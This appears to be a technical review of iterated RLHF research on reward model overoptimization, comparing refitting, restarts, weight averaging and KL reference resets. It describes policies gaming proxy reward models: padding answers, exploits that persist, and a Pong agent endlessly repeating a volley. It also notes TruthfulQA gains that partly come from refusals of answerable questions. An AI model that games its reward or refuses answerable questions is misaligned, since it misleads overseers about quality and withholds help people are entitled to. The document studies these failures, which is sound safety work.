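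Under standard iteration, the policy approached the peak and then drifted away, but with FPO it reached the peak. This result held across five random seeds, although the correction had access to the true utility throughout.

The language model experiment started from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a chat model with about a billion parameters. In each of 500 rounds, the policy wrote eight answers to one prompt, each at most 32 tokens. Standard iteration picked the answer with the highest proxy reward, while FPO added its correction before picking. The policy then trained to make the chosen answer more probable. The reward model trained on a comparison between that answer and one from a frozen copy of the original Llama model. The researchers trained only the reward model's final layer, its head.

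The frozen Llama model also served as the oracle. It rated an answer by the answer's average log-probability per token, so answers scored well when the original model assigned their tokens high probability. The FPO result is hard to interpret because a correction toward this oracle is also a correction toward the policy's starting point, much like a KL penalty. The runs had no explicit KL penalty, and the researchers didn't test whether adding one to standard iteration would have worked as well.

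After training, another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, compared the policies' answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO with oracle vs. standard iteration | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead FPO vs. standard iteration | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| FPO with oracle vs. lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

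The lookahead version is the one developers could use, and its advantage is small. It won on 30% of all questions and lost on 25%. The reported p-value of 0.029 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.057. Each method was also trained only once, so the p-values account for variation between questions but not between random seeds.

The weak result doesn't seem to come from getting the direction of the reward model's errors wrong. In 93% of cases, the lookahead estimate matched the oracle on whether the reward model was overconfident or underconfident. It also changed which answer the policy trained on in 45% of rounds.

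Some of the advantage of FPO with the oracle may come from refusals. The judge's instructions were to punish confident falsehoods. When asked which common vaccines permanently modify DNA, the standard policy correctly answered that none do, while the policy trained with the oracle declined to give information. When asked how much of the brain people use, the standard policy wrongly answered 2%, and the policy trained with the oracle declined again. Gauthier and colleagues selected these examples, so they don't show how often refusals decided a comparison.

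A more basic problem is that the comparisons don't include the original Llama model. Alignment collapse would mean that standard iteration had made the answers worse. Two modified procedures beat standard iteration on this test, but standard iteration might itself have improved on the original model. The appendix also leaves out the original model when it reports scores on general knowledge and science questions, where all three trained policies perform about equally.

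### What it takes to entrench an error

In the earlier example, response A has a score of 5 but a true utility of 1. Training the reward model on A's correct label lowers that score, and if the policy keeps producing A, the training data includes more and more evidence against it. Training directly on an exploited response should therefore shrink the error rather than reinforce it.

Gauthier and colleagues argue in their appendix that by the time the reward model has corrected an error, the policy has shifted to other responses that the reward model scores incorrectly. That would produce a succession of different exploits. The same error would last only if something blocked or undid the correction.

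One possible cause is limited capacity, since a small reward model may correct one score by making another less accurate. To test this, the researchers enlarged the hidden layers from 32 units to 256 in the ten-dimensional task, keeping the 50-sample buffer and leaving out FPO. With the larger layers, standard iteration largely avoided collapse. The reward model in the Llama experiment was also limited because only its head could change, but the researchers didn't repeat that experiment with a fully trainable reward model.

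Refitting on only recent samples could also undo a correction, because the evidence against an exploit drops out of the buffer after the policy abandons it. The results are mixed. Buffers of 1, 50 and 500 samples didn't reliably prevent collapse with the small reward model, but keeping the full history, which grew to 20,000 samples, brought standard iteration close to the best possible utility.

A buffer of 500 covers only the last 100 of the 4,000 rounds, so it may be too short to retain evidence from early in training. But the full history also gives the reward model far more data, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of more data from the effect of older data. Khorsandi and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect older data to help, though they prove convergence to a stable point, which need not be a good one.

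Too little variety in the policy's responses might matter as much as either. In the proof with the linear reward model, the policy produces a single response per round, and the labels never show which direction would be better. In the ten-dimensional task, the standard deviation of the noise in the policy's responses fell from 0.1 to 0.001 during training, so late buffers probably held very similar responses. The researchers didn't vary this noise separately, so its contribution is unknown.

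Biased labels would entrench an error most directly, because each refit would reinforce it. Neither the main experiments nor the ablations test this, because every label came from the true utility function or from the oracle that defined good answers.

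## Simulated-labeler experiments on whether overoptimization shrinks

Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds of iterated RLHF with a simulated labeler to test directly whether retraining a reward model corrects its errors or entrenches them. When each round restarted from the SFT policy, overoptimization shrank regardless of which preference data they kept. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained in the fourth.

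### The setup

The prompts came from AlpacaFarm, a benchmark of 52,000 instructions for simulating RLHF. The policy was a Pythia language model with 410 million parameters. In each round, the policy from the previous round wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters chose the better one. The researchers then trained a proxy reward model with 70 million parameters, or 160 million in some runs, and optimized the policy against it for 6,000 PPO steps. Every 300 steps, they used both reward models to score the policy's answers to 2,000 unseen instructions.

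They ran each configuration with eight random seeds, except one, which they ran with four. A single four-round run took about 35 hours on one A100 GPU, plus about 18 hours for the gold model's scoring. They chose the small policy partly to save compute.

The KL penalty was so weak that it did almost nothing to stop policies from drifting. With a coefficient of 0.0001, a policy 200 nats from its reference loses only 0.02 points of reward. This makes overoptimization easy to observe, but policies trained with a stronger penalty or for less time might never reach the distances where these policies did worst.

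To combine results across seeds, the researchers grouped checkpoints by KL divergence and averaged the gold scores in each group. An average at high KL therefore includes only the runs that reached that KL, and these may come from different seeds in different rounds.

### Why average scores can miss the worst errors

The proxy and gold models can have nearly the same average score even when the proxy badly overrates a few answers. Suppose the gold model gives each of 1,000 answers a score of 0, while the proxy gives 990 of them a 0 and the other ten a 5. The averages differ by only 0.05. But a policy that produced these answers in proportion to exp(proxy score), the optimum under a KL penalty with β = 1, would produce the ten overrated answers about 60% of the time instead of 1%.

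Wolf and colleagues therefore compared the whole distribution of proxy scores with the distribution of gold scores, using a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). They first rescaled each model's scores to have mean 0 and variance 1, because adding a constant to a reward or multiplying it by a positive number doesn't change which policy is better. They then measured the similarity of two scores with a function k, which is 1 when the scores are equal and falls toward 0 as they move apart:

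MMD² = average k(proxy, proxy′) + average k(gold, gold′) − 2 · average k(proxy, gold)

If the proxy and gold scores have the same distribution, scores are as similar across the two models as within each one, and the MMD is close to zero. If the proxy gives a cluster of high scores that the gold scores lack, the average similarity across the models falls and the MMD rises.

The MMD ignores which answer received which score. For example, a proxy might give padded answers 1 and plain answers −1, while the gold model does the reverse. If half the answers are padded and half are plain, both models produce the same collection of scores, so the MMD is about zero, even though they disagree on every comparison between a padded answer and a plain one. A low MMD therefore doesn't establish that the reward models agree, though a high one is evidence that they differ.

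### What changed over four rounds

The most complete round-by-round results are for runs that kept all preference pairs and restarted the policy from the SFT weights. In these runs, the gap between average proxy and gold scores narrowed with each round, and the policy reached higher gold scores at a given KL divergence. Beyond about 200 nats, the gold score fell below zero in round one but stayed positive in round four.

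In every round, the MMD fell at first and then rose again at high KL, most sharply in the first round. This may be because each round's policy restarts from the SFT weights, while the reward model's newest training pairs come from the previous round's policy. As the new policy improves, it first approaches the responses in those pairs and then moves past them.

Retraining seems to postpone overoptimization rather than resolve it, since the mismatch returns further out. The results don't rule out new exploits replacing old ones, because Wolf and colleagues tracked scores and KL divergence, not which exploits the policies used.

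The flattening after three rounds does not establish a general limit on iteration, because a 70-million-parameter reward model may have come close to the best fit it can achieve. The 160-million-parameter proxies did consistently better.

### Newer labels or more labels

Wolf and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the training data, which helps separate the benefit of newer labels from the benefit of more labels.

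| Training data for the reward model | Labels collected so far | Labels used in training | Source of the responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round one | 1,000 | 1,000 | SFT policy |
| Round four, all pairs | 4,000 | 4,000 | SFT policy and three later policies |
| Round four, sample across rounds | 4,000 | 1,000 | SFT policy and three later policies |
| Round four, newest pairs only | 4,000 | 1,000 | Policy from round three |

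Keeping all pairs gave the highest gold scores, especially between 50 and 200 nats, and was already ahead in round two. Sampling across rounds did slightly better than using only the newest pairs. But by round four, both of these smaller datasets had also produced large improvements over round one and kept the gold score positive beyond 200 nats.

The newest-only result is the best evidence in this experiment that fresh responses help. Its reward model trained on the same number of labels in round four as in round one, so a larger training set can't explain the improvement. The earlier labels still contributed indirectly, because they shaped the policy that wrote the new responses. This was also the configuration with only four seeds.

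The amount of data also matters. The all-pairs and sampled datasets both cover every round, but the all-pairs dataset is four times as large. It also gave the reward model four times as many training updates, since the researchers made five passes over each dataset. Extra passes over the same comparisons didn't help Gao and colleagues, so the benefit more likely comes from the added labels than from the added updates. Covering more instructions seems to matter less. Drawing the sample so that every instruction appeared exactly once brought only a slight gain, between 100 and 250 nats.

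The first round may have been unusually easy to improve on, because it had only 1,000 labels, and Gao and colleagues' reward models needed roughly 2,000 to do much better than chance. Reward models trained on all pairs have 2,000 labels by round two. But reaching that number can't fully explain the improvement, because the reward models trained only on the newest pairs also improved, and they never trained on more than 1,000.

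### The same number of labels from the SFT policy

Wolf and colleagues report no run, in either the main results or the appendices, that trains a reward model on 4,000 labels for responses from the SFT policy alone and then optimizes a policy against it. Without this important control, their results don't show whether someone who can afford 4,000 labels should spread them over four rounds or buy them all at the start.

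A larger experiment comes close to supplying this comparison. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma language model on up to 200,000 simulated labels. A reward model trained on human feedback and based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger language model, supplied the labels. It assigned each response in a pair a probability of winning and drew the winner from those probabilities, so the labels were noisy.

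One procedure, offline RLHF, collected every label on responses from the SFT policy. Another, periodic RLHF, collected 25,600 labels at a time. After each batch, it refitted the reward model from its original weights on all labels so far and retrained the policy from the SFT weights. Reaching 200,000 labels takes about eight rounds. Periodic RLHF is essentially the configuration that did best for Wolf and colleagues, but with a larger model and far more labels.

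Asghari and colleagues compared the two procedures using the same number of labels and found that periodic RLHF beat the SFT policy clearly more often. The advantage must therefore come from where the responses were sampled.

However, this result compares only the best policy from each procedure. The researchers saved a checkpoint every 160 updates and kept the one with the highest win rate on a set of test prompts, as judged by the simulated labeler, so a run that peaked and then collapsed would be scored at its peak. Fresh responses raised the best quality achieved, but the win rates don't show whether they also made the later decline smaller. Determining that would require the full gold curves from both procedures.

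Which pairs are labeled may matter as much as how recently they were sampled. In a third procedure, Asghari and colleagues sampled sixteen responses to each prompt and attached 100 small networks to the reward model, each predicting which response in a pair the labeler would prefer. They then requested a label for the pair on which the predictions varied most. For a prompt asking whether a comment was positive or negative, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

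This procedure matched offline RLHF with 200,000 labels while using fewer than 20,000. It also updated both models after every batch of 64 labels, so pair selection doesn't explain all of the tenfold reduction in labels. The researchers project a thousandfold reduction at a million labels, but they got that figure by extending fitted curves well beyond the 200,000 labels they used.

### Combining reward models from earlier rounds

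Old reward models might preserve information from old labels without retraining on them. With 70-million-parameter proxies, Wolf and colleagues found little benefit from combining them. Averaging the scores or weights of all reward models so far worked about as well as using the newest one alone. All these methods improved on round one, but none matched training on all the preference pairs so far. Coste and colleagues had also seen limited gains from averaging scores in a single round.

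A plausible reason for the weak result over several rounds is that the round-one reward model was trained only on SFT responses, so by round four it is scoring answers unlike any in its training data. Averaging gives its errors the same weight as the newest model's scores. Retraining on the old pairs avoids this problem because a single reward model is fit to the old and new comparisons together.

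The ranking changed with the larger, 160-million-parameter proxies. Averaging the scores and taking the lowest score both improved substantially, and by round four they approached the results of keeping all pairs. Taking the lowest score works only if at least one model doesn't overrate a given exploit, which may be more likely with larger models. Wolf and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly, and two small model sizes are too few to establish a trend.

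### Refitting on old labels

Ackermann and colleagues tested their method of reweighting the original labels toward the current policy by dividing training into stages and refitting the reward model between them. For a pair of responses y₁ and y₂, the full weight is

w = [π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x)] / [π₀(y₁ | x) · π₀(y₂ | x)]

where π is the current policy and π₀ is the SFT policy that wrote the responses. The policy then continued training from its latest weights, with the KL penalty now measured from the policy at the end of the previous stage.

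The experiments used an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model and about 278,000 labeled pairs. The table gives each policy's win rate against the dataset's reference answers, as judged by the gold model. A two-stage run refits the reward model once, and a three-stage run refits it twice.

| Task and policy | One reward model throughout | Two stages | Three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
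| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Short chat answers, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Short chat answers, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The first row is an average over three seeds, with standard deviations of about 2 to 3 percentage points. Every other row comes from a single seed. The gains were larger for summaries than for chat.

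Much of the gain may come from moving the KL reference rather than from changing the reward model. In a separate single-seed experiment on summaries, ordinary PPO won 59.6% of comparisons. Moving the KL reference while keeping the original reward model raised this to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three. Moving the reference therefore accounted for 7.9 of the 9 points gained by the two-stage method, and the remaining 1.1 points are well within the variation between seeds. Weakening the KL penalty in ordinary PPO also helped, but less than the full method did.

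The weights were also much closer to equal than the theory requires. Because full weights vary so widely that a few pairs can dominate the fit, Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power 0.001 in the language model experiments. A pair that is e¹⁰⁰ times as probable under the current policy as under the SFT policy would get a weight of at most about 1.1, and one that is e¹⁰⁰ times less probable would get about 0.9, so almost every pair counts about the same. Powers from 0.001 to 0.03 all beat ordinary PPO, but win rates didn't rise or fall steadily with the power. A power of zero, which treats all pairs equally, would be the natural test of whether the reweighting contributes anything.

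Full weights did work in a toy problem. The policy chose points in a plane with a bumpy reward surface, and the reward model was a network with only four hidden units, too small to represent the whole surface. Refitting with full weights made the network more accurate near the current policy, and the policy came close to the optimum in three stages. Without refitting, progress stalled. This supports the argument that a limited reward model needs to fit different regions at different times. However, old labels can help only where the SFT policy produced enough relevant responses. That is easy to arrange in two dimensions, but a language model may learn an exploit that appears in none of the original responses, and reweighting cannot supply labels for it.

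Refitting the reward model every 25,000 or 50,000 training samples gave lower gold scores than refitting it every 100,000. Ackermann and colleagues suspect that the value network, which predicts the reward PPO should expect, was responsible, because they reset it whenever the reward model changed and its early predictions were poor. The scaling law of Gao and colleagues, in which additional rounds always help at a fixed total distance, doesn't include any loss from such resets. Asghari and colleagues state that periodic RLHF improves as its rounds get shorter, but their policy updates don't use a value network, so the two findings may not conflict.

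### Signs of entrenched errors

If retraining mainly reinforced the errors that the policy exploits, as Gauthier and colleagues argue, the gap between proxy and gold scores should widen over rounds. In Wolf and colleagues' runs, the gap narrowed, even when a small reward model trained only on the newest pairs. In Gauthier and colleagues' ten-dimensional task, by contrast, a small network and a short memory for old samples coincided with collapse.

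The two experiments differ in ways that could explain this. Wolf and colleagues restarted the policy each round and trained the reward model on at least 1,000 labels. The policy in the ten-dimensional task never restarted and supplied only five new samples a round. The language model results are therefore evidence against the idea that refitting generally causes entrenchment, but not against the idea that entrenchment occurs when the loop is nearly continuous. An average score could also hide a single exploit that persists while the reward model corrects others. When Wolf and colleagues instead started each round from the latest policy, overoptimized runs did not recover, but the cause could be the policy's weights as much as the reward model.

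Asghari and colleagues used a nearly continuous loop in their online procedures, updating the reward model after every 64 labels and continuing from the latest policy weights. Earlier versions of this approach improved for a while and then collapsed, despite a constant supply of new labels.

The researchers eliminated the collapse by adding a small positive constant to every training signal in the policy update. Before this change, the signal for each response in a pair was the reward model's estimate of that response's chance of winning, minus one half. Because the researchers trained on each pair in both orders, the push toward one response was as strong as the push away from the other. The constant tilted training toward making responses more probable.

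Since the constant doesn't alter how the reward model learns, unstable policy training may have caused some of the collapse. But a gentler policy update might also make the policy slower to exploit a bad reward model, so the experiment doesn't rule out entrenched errors. It shows that fresh labels, even in batches of 64, aren't enough to keep training stable.

### A labeler that never changes

All of these experiments on language models measure success with a fixed gold model, which gives a pair of answers the same scores in round four as in round one. People may find the later comparisons harder as the answers become more alike or more persuasive, and their standards may shift. The simulations leave out these changes in human judgment, which could make a reward model worse.

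The gold model's scores may also be unreliable at high KL. In the AlpacaFarm experiments, the gold model is itself a trained reward model with 7 billion parameters, and answers from a policy 200 nats from its start may be as unlike its training data as they are unlike the proxy's. The negative gold scores in round one are a clear warning, but positive scores in later rounds are harder to interpret. They could mean that the answers are good or that the policy has learned to produce something both models score too highly.

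Ackermann and colleagues partly addressed this by replacing the gold reward model with GPT-4.1 nano, a small general-purpose language model that compared answers directly. The win rate rose from 57.0% with ordinary PPO to 62.9% with two stages and 70.4% with three, so the benefit doesn't depend on one type of simulated labeler. However, GPT-4.1 nano both labeled the training pairs and judged the final policies, so a policy could still raise its win rate by learning consistent errors in GPT-4.1 nano's preferences.

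Small policies may also have fewer ways to exploit a reward model. Wolf and colleagues justified their 410-million-parameter policy by citing Gao and colleagues' comparison of policy sizes, but that comparison used larger policies and only a single round. The AlpacaFarm policy wrote at most 256 tokens per answer, which leaves little room for a long argument that sounds convincing but is wrong.

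## Starting each round from the original, the latest or an averaged policy

Wolf and colleagues restarted every round from the SFT policy in the simulations where overoptimization shrank over four rounds. They also tried starting each round from the latest policy or from an average of earlier policies. Restarting from the SFT policy was the most robust choice. Policies that continued from the latest weights did not recover after badly overoptimizing, even with new labels and a refitted reward model each round.

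### Three starting points

The averaging method is called linear interpolation towards initialization (LITI). If Sₖ is the policy's weights at the start of round k and Tₖ its weights at the end, the next round starts from

Sₖ₊₁ = (1 − η)Sₖ + ηTₖ

The table shows what each start contains when η is 0.3.

| Start of | SFT policy | Policy trained in round one | Policy trained in round two | Policy trained in round three |
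|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round two | 70% | 30% | | |
| Round three | 49% | 21% | 30% | |
| Round four | 34.3% | 14.7% | 21% | 30% |

The share of the round-one policy halves by round four, but its influence doesn't fade that quickly. The policies from rounds two and three started from weights that already contained part of it. If Δₖ = Tₖ − Sₖ is the change that training makes in round k, the formula becomes

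Sₖ₊₁ = S₁ + η(Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₖ)

Each change enters the next start at 30% of its size and stays at 30% until later training reverses it. If the policy learns to pad its answers in round one, interpolation weakens that change once and doesn't keep weakening it. (A 30% change in the weights needn't produce 30% as much padding, because behavior isn't a linear function of the weights.)

### Results over four rounds

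To test continuing from the latest policy, Wolf and colleagues trained each reward model on a sample of preference pairs from all rounds. The policy overoptimized in rounds one and two and never recovered, and its mean gold reward did not exceed zero in rounds three and four. A matched configuration that used the same sampling scheme but restarted the policy from the SFT weights improved in every round.

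Interpolation did better than continuing from the latest policy but worse than restarting from the original. Its gold reward rose steadily on average, but the seeds that had overoptimized most strongly did not recover.

Interpolation improved substantially when the researchers replaced the 70-million-parameter reward model with one of 160 million. They suggest that a larger reward model better guides a policy that needs to recover, and that it also causes less overoptimization, so the policies that go into the average are safer. They expect that interpolation could match or overtake restarting after more rounds, but they ran only four, which is too few to tell. They also don't report η, which matters because interpolation with a small η is close to restarting.

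These methods are hard to compare at equal KL divergence from the SFT policy. By round four, the interpolated and continued policies start the round at a high KL, so they have no low-KL scores to compare with those of a restarted policy. A restarted policy may be far into its training by the time it reaches the KL where a continued policy starts.

The results also depend on how much the first round damaged the policy. The rounds were long and had almost no KL penalty, so overoptimization was severe. Developers who stopped round one near its peak in gold reward would begin round two with a much better policy. Wolf and colleagues recommend early stopping for anyone who doesn't restart, but they didn't test whether it makes continuing from the latest policy safe.

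### What failed to recover

The simplest explanation is that an old exploit persisted in the policy's weights. Wolf and colleagues can't confirm this because they didn't track individual exploits.

Their own explanation is a loss of entropy, meaning that the policy's responses became less varied during prolonged training. They report no entropy measurements to support this, but the mechanism is plausible. Suppose a policy writes a plain answer with probability p and a padded one otherwise, and a corrected reward model now scores the plain answer g points higher. The slope of the expected reward with respect to the log-odds of the plain answer is

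p(1 − p)g

The slope is 0.25g at p = 0.5 but about 0.001g at p = 0.001, so learning starts roughly 250 times more slowly at the lower probability. The PPO runs also collected 256 responses at a time, so if one response in 1,000 is plain, 77% of batches contain no plain responses. The policy would therefore barely change even if the reward model were right about padding.

Lost entropy and a persistent exploit can occur separately. A policy might keep an exploit, such as ending every answer with a summary, while its answers otherwise vary widely, or it might lose entropy and give the same good answer every time. One way to check for lost entropy would be to sample many responses to each prompt and score them with the gold model. If the best response is much better than the average one, the policy still produces something worth learning from, and lack of variety is probably not the main problem.

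A third possibility is that the KL reference moved. When two policies have similar weights, the KL divergence between them is approximately

½ uᵀFu

where u is the difference in weights and F, the Fisher information matrix, measures how strongly changes in the weights alter the response probabilities. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) uses this approximation to show that the penalty's pull grows in proportion to u. If a round starts from a padding policy and also uses that policy as the reference, u is zero at the start, so the penalty exerts no pull back toward the SFT policy.

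This is very unlikely to be the main cause in these runs. Wolf and colleagues measured KL divergence from the start of each round when they used interpolation, but their penalty coefficient of 0.0001 was too small for the choice of reference to matter much.

The reward models could also have caused the failures, because they were trained on responses from badly overoptimized policies. Training a new policy from the SFT weights against a reward model from the failed runs would separate the two possible causes, but Wolf and colleagues report no such run.

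Whatever the cause, the failure conflicts with the assumption behind Gao and colleagues' iterated scaling law that the policy learns as easily in every round as in the first. Under the law, the gold reward can decline steadily across rounds if each round is long enough to lose more than it gains, but it should still rise at the start of every round before it falls. If a later round lacks that initial rise, the assumption does not hold.

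### Partial resets and merged policies

Several methods keep some of a policy's progress without continuing directly from its latest weights. Researchers have tested most of them against a single fixed reward model, so the results show whether a reset limits overoptimization of one reward but provide little evidence about whether it removes an exploit after the reward has changed.

Elastic Reset, which Noukhovitch and colleagues proposed in 2023, repeatedly moves the policy partway back to its starting point. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Training keeps a moving average of the policy's weights. At regular intervals, the average replaces the policy, and the average is then reset to the initial policy. Each reset discards the most recent changes, while the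 reward function stays the same. In tests that included translation and a technical question-answering chatbot, policies recovered quickly after resets and reached higher reward with less drift in the same number of steps.

The interpolation step that Wolf and colleagues tested comes from a more elaborate method, *WARP* (Ramé, Ferret and colleagues, 2024). WARP trains two policies from the same start, with the prompts in a different order for each. It then merges their weights and starts the next iteration 30% of the way from the old start to the merged policy.

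The two runs change the weights in nearly perpendicular directions. Averaging two perpendicular changes of equal length gives a change only 71% as long, so Ramé and colleagues use spherical interpolation, which preserves the length by multiplying each change by about 0.71 instead of 0.5. A change that only one run makes shrinks to 71%, while any small component that both runs share grows to 141%. Because both runs optimize the same reward model, merging may dilute an exploit that one run found by chance and strengthen one that both found.

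Ramé and colleagues ran five iterations with the language model Gemma 7B against one fixed reward model. The trade-off between reward and KL divergence improved at every iteration, by less each time. Results in side-by-side comparisons with other models improved only until the third iteration. Against Mixtral 8x7B, the five scores were 0.13, 0.16, 0.18, 0.16 and 0.17, on a scale where 0.5 means "slightly better" and 1 means "better".

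The stall in judged quality may be an early sign of overoptimization, though differences of 0.02 may be noise. The researchers used the largest reward model available, so they could not use a larger one as a gold standard. They caution that their reward model approximates human preferences well only near the SFT policy.

### Moving averages as the KL reference

The same method also computes the KL penalty against a moving average of the policy's own weights instead of the SFT policy. The average typically shifts 1% of the way toward the current policy at every step. At that rate, half of the average comes from the last 69 steps, and after 9,000 steps the SFT policy's direct share is negligible. The penalty therefore limits how fast the policy moves, but not how far it eventually gets from the SFT policy.

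Ramé and colleagues found that, with the SFT policy as a fixed reference, the reward leveled off at about −0.62 when the penalty coefficient was 0.1 and at −0.46 when it was 0.01. With no penalty, the reward rose very quickly, but KL divergence reached 200 after about 1,000 steps. With the moving reference, the reward kept rising at a more controlled pace. *BOND* (2024), which trains a policy to imitate the best of several sampled responses, reports a similar pattern with a moving average, where the reward improves continuously while KL divergence grows linearly. Neither result establishes that the extra reward reflects better answers.

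Asghari and colleagues combine a moving-average reference with a reward model that they keep refitting. Once they stabilized the policy update, their online runs improved without collapsing, so continuing from the latest policy can work. But they refitted the reward model far more often than Wolf and colleagues did, so the policy had much less time to exploit each version.

### Resetting the reference in jumps

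Training can also keep the reference policy fixed for a while and then replace it with the current policy. Ackermann and colleagues call this a reference reset and usually do one every 200 training steps. A reset doesn't change the current policy's weights or the reward model.

They tested resets on summaries of Reddit posts, with an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model as the labeler. They trained policies with either group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each response's reward with the average for several responses to the same prompt, or direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Gorbatovski and colleagues had previously added reference resets to DPO in their TR-DPO method. The table gives win rates against the dataset's reference summaries, as judged by the gold model.

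| Training method | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, fixed reference | 45.9% | 68.0% | 48.5% | 71.6% |
| DPO with resets (TR-DPO) | 45.5% | 66.6% | 49.7% | 73.4% |
| GRPO, fixed reference | 62.2% | 68.5% | 54.1% | 82.5% |
| GRPO with resets | 78.1% | 76.4% | 70.2% | 82.0% |

Resets helped GRPO greatly in three of the four cases and made little difference to DPO. The benefit didn't carry over reliably to AlpacaFarm instructions, where GPT-4.1 nano supplied the labels. There, resets did slightly better than an ordinary KL penalty with a 0.5-billion-parameter policy (17.4% against 16.9%) but worse with a 3-billion-parameter one (49.2% against 52.8%). In three repetitions with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, they did better once and worse twice.

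The large gains on summaries are surprising, because in theory resets only weaken the KL penalty. If each stage reaches its optimum, the policy after stage k is the previous policy reweighted by exp(r/β), where r is the proxy reward and β the penalty coefficient. Applying this k times gives

πₖ(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(k · r(x, y) / β)

which is also the optimum for a single stage with the original reference and a penalty of β/k. Five stages with β at 0.3 should therefore match one long run with β at 0.06. Ackermann and colleagues made this comparison and found similar proxy rewards after 1,200 steps, but a much higher gold reward with resets. Keeping the original reference and lowering the penalty in steps recovered only part of the difference.

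They attribute the rest to the path training takes. After the proxy reward levels off within a stage, the gradients keep shrinking, and the policy settles where small changes to its weights have little effect on the reward. In their runs, the fixed reward model also became more accurate on the policy's responses during this period. On their account, many exploits are narrow peaks in the reward, which a policy in a flatter region avoids.

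Longer stages worked better, as this explanation predicts. The result also suggests another reason why refitting too often lowered the gold reward in Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama's experiments, since GRPO has no value network to reset but still benefits from longer stages.

The explanation doesn't cover every exploit. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model may have broad regions where the reward is flat but wrong, and that their method could favor these regions. Padding might be an example, since many different answers can end with a summary and still score well.

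### When the reference and the reward both change

These experiments kept one reward model, but the same algebra shows what could happen in iterated RLHF. If stage k uses its own reward model rₖ and takes the previous stage's policy as its reference, the optimum becomes

πₖ(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp([r₁(x, y) + r₂(x, y) + … + rₖ(x, y)] / β)

The errors of every earlier reward model remain in the sum. Suppose β is 1 and the first reward model gives an answer 2 extra points for a closing summary. At the optimum, the odds of a summary rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4. If the second reward model scores answers the same with or without a summary, the odds stay 7.4 times as high. It would have to score answers with a summary 2 points lower to return the odds to their original level. With the SFT policy as a fixed reference, scoring them the same would be enough.

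Restarting the weights doesn't change this result, because the optimum depends on the reference policy, not on where training begins. If developers restart from the SFT policy but penalize distance from the previous round's policy, the padding can still return. After k rounds, the formula is equivalent to optimizing the average of all the reward models so far with a penalty of β/k, so a moving reference has much the same effect as an ensemble that keeps every reward model.

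Real training usually stops before reaching these optima, so the calculation is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size. The effect also does not necessarily outweigh the benefits of moving the reference. Win rates usually rose when Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama refitted the reward model on reweighted labels and moved the reference at the same time.

### The cost of restarting

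A policy that restarts from the SFT weights must relearn its earlier gains. In the four-round simulations, Wolf and colleagues used 24,000 PPO steps per run, but only the last 6,000 trained the final policy. The other 18,000 contributed indirectly, by producing responses for labelers to compare. If the last round is too short for the policy to relearn those gains, the final policy can be worse than the previous one, even with a better reward model. The researchers note that restarting limits the gains from continued optimization.

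A policy restarted from the SFT model may improve faster the second time, because the new reward model was trained on new kinds of responses that earlier policies produced. Policies recovered quickly under Elastic Reset, which is encouraging, but they kept part of their progress and were trained on the same reward as before. With a refitted reward model, how long a full restart takes to catch up probably depends on how much the previous policy had learned to do that the SFT policy rarely does.

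Reference resets require many more gradient steps, and Ackermann and colleagues found 400 steps per stage too computationally demanding for regular use despite the better results. The five iterations of Ramé and colleagues took 66,000 training steps across both runs, compared with 9,000 for a single run as long as those in the first iteration.

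## Training a fresh policy on a reward model fitted to another policy

Restarting from the SFT policy discards the weight changes from earlier rounds, but the restarted policy then has to learn from a reward model fitted largely to another policy's responses. In games and simulated control tasks, new policies learned to exploit some reward models that had worked well for another policy. Comparisons from early in training can cover some of the behavior a new policy starts with, but keeping them hasn't always prevented failure.

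### The retraining test

Researchers check for this problem by training a policy and a reward model together, freezing the final reward model, and training a new policy against it from scratch. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) call the original policy the sampler and the new one the relearner. Their simulations supply the true reward, so they can use it to score both policies.

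If the sampler does well and the relearner does badly, the usual interpretation is that the reward model corrected the sampler's mistakes without capturing the task. For example, when a robot is learning to run, early labels penalize falling over. Once the robot stays upright, new labels only compare faster running with slower running, and the reward model can become wrong about falls without affecting the robot's training. A new robot falls at first, so it needs accurate rewards for falls to learn to run. McKinney and colleagues argue that a procedure like this has learned a policy rather than a reward function.

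A low true score doesn't always mean the reward model is at fault, since the new policy may have failed to learn for other reasons. The predicted reward helps tell these cases apart. If it is high while the true reward is low, the new policy has found an exploit in the reward model. If both are low, the reinforcement learning algorithm probably failed to optimize the predicted reward.

### Evidence from Atari games

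A related failure appeared in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), in which Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained game-playing policies on comparisons between clips one to two seconds long. They normally collected labels throughout training, but in one variation they collected them all at the start, using about 5,000 simulated labels for Atari games. In Pong, the resulting policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and it repeated the same volley endlessly.

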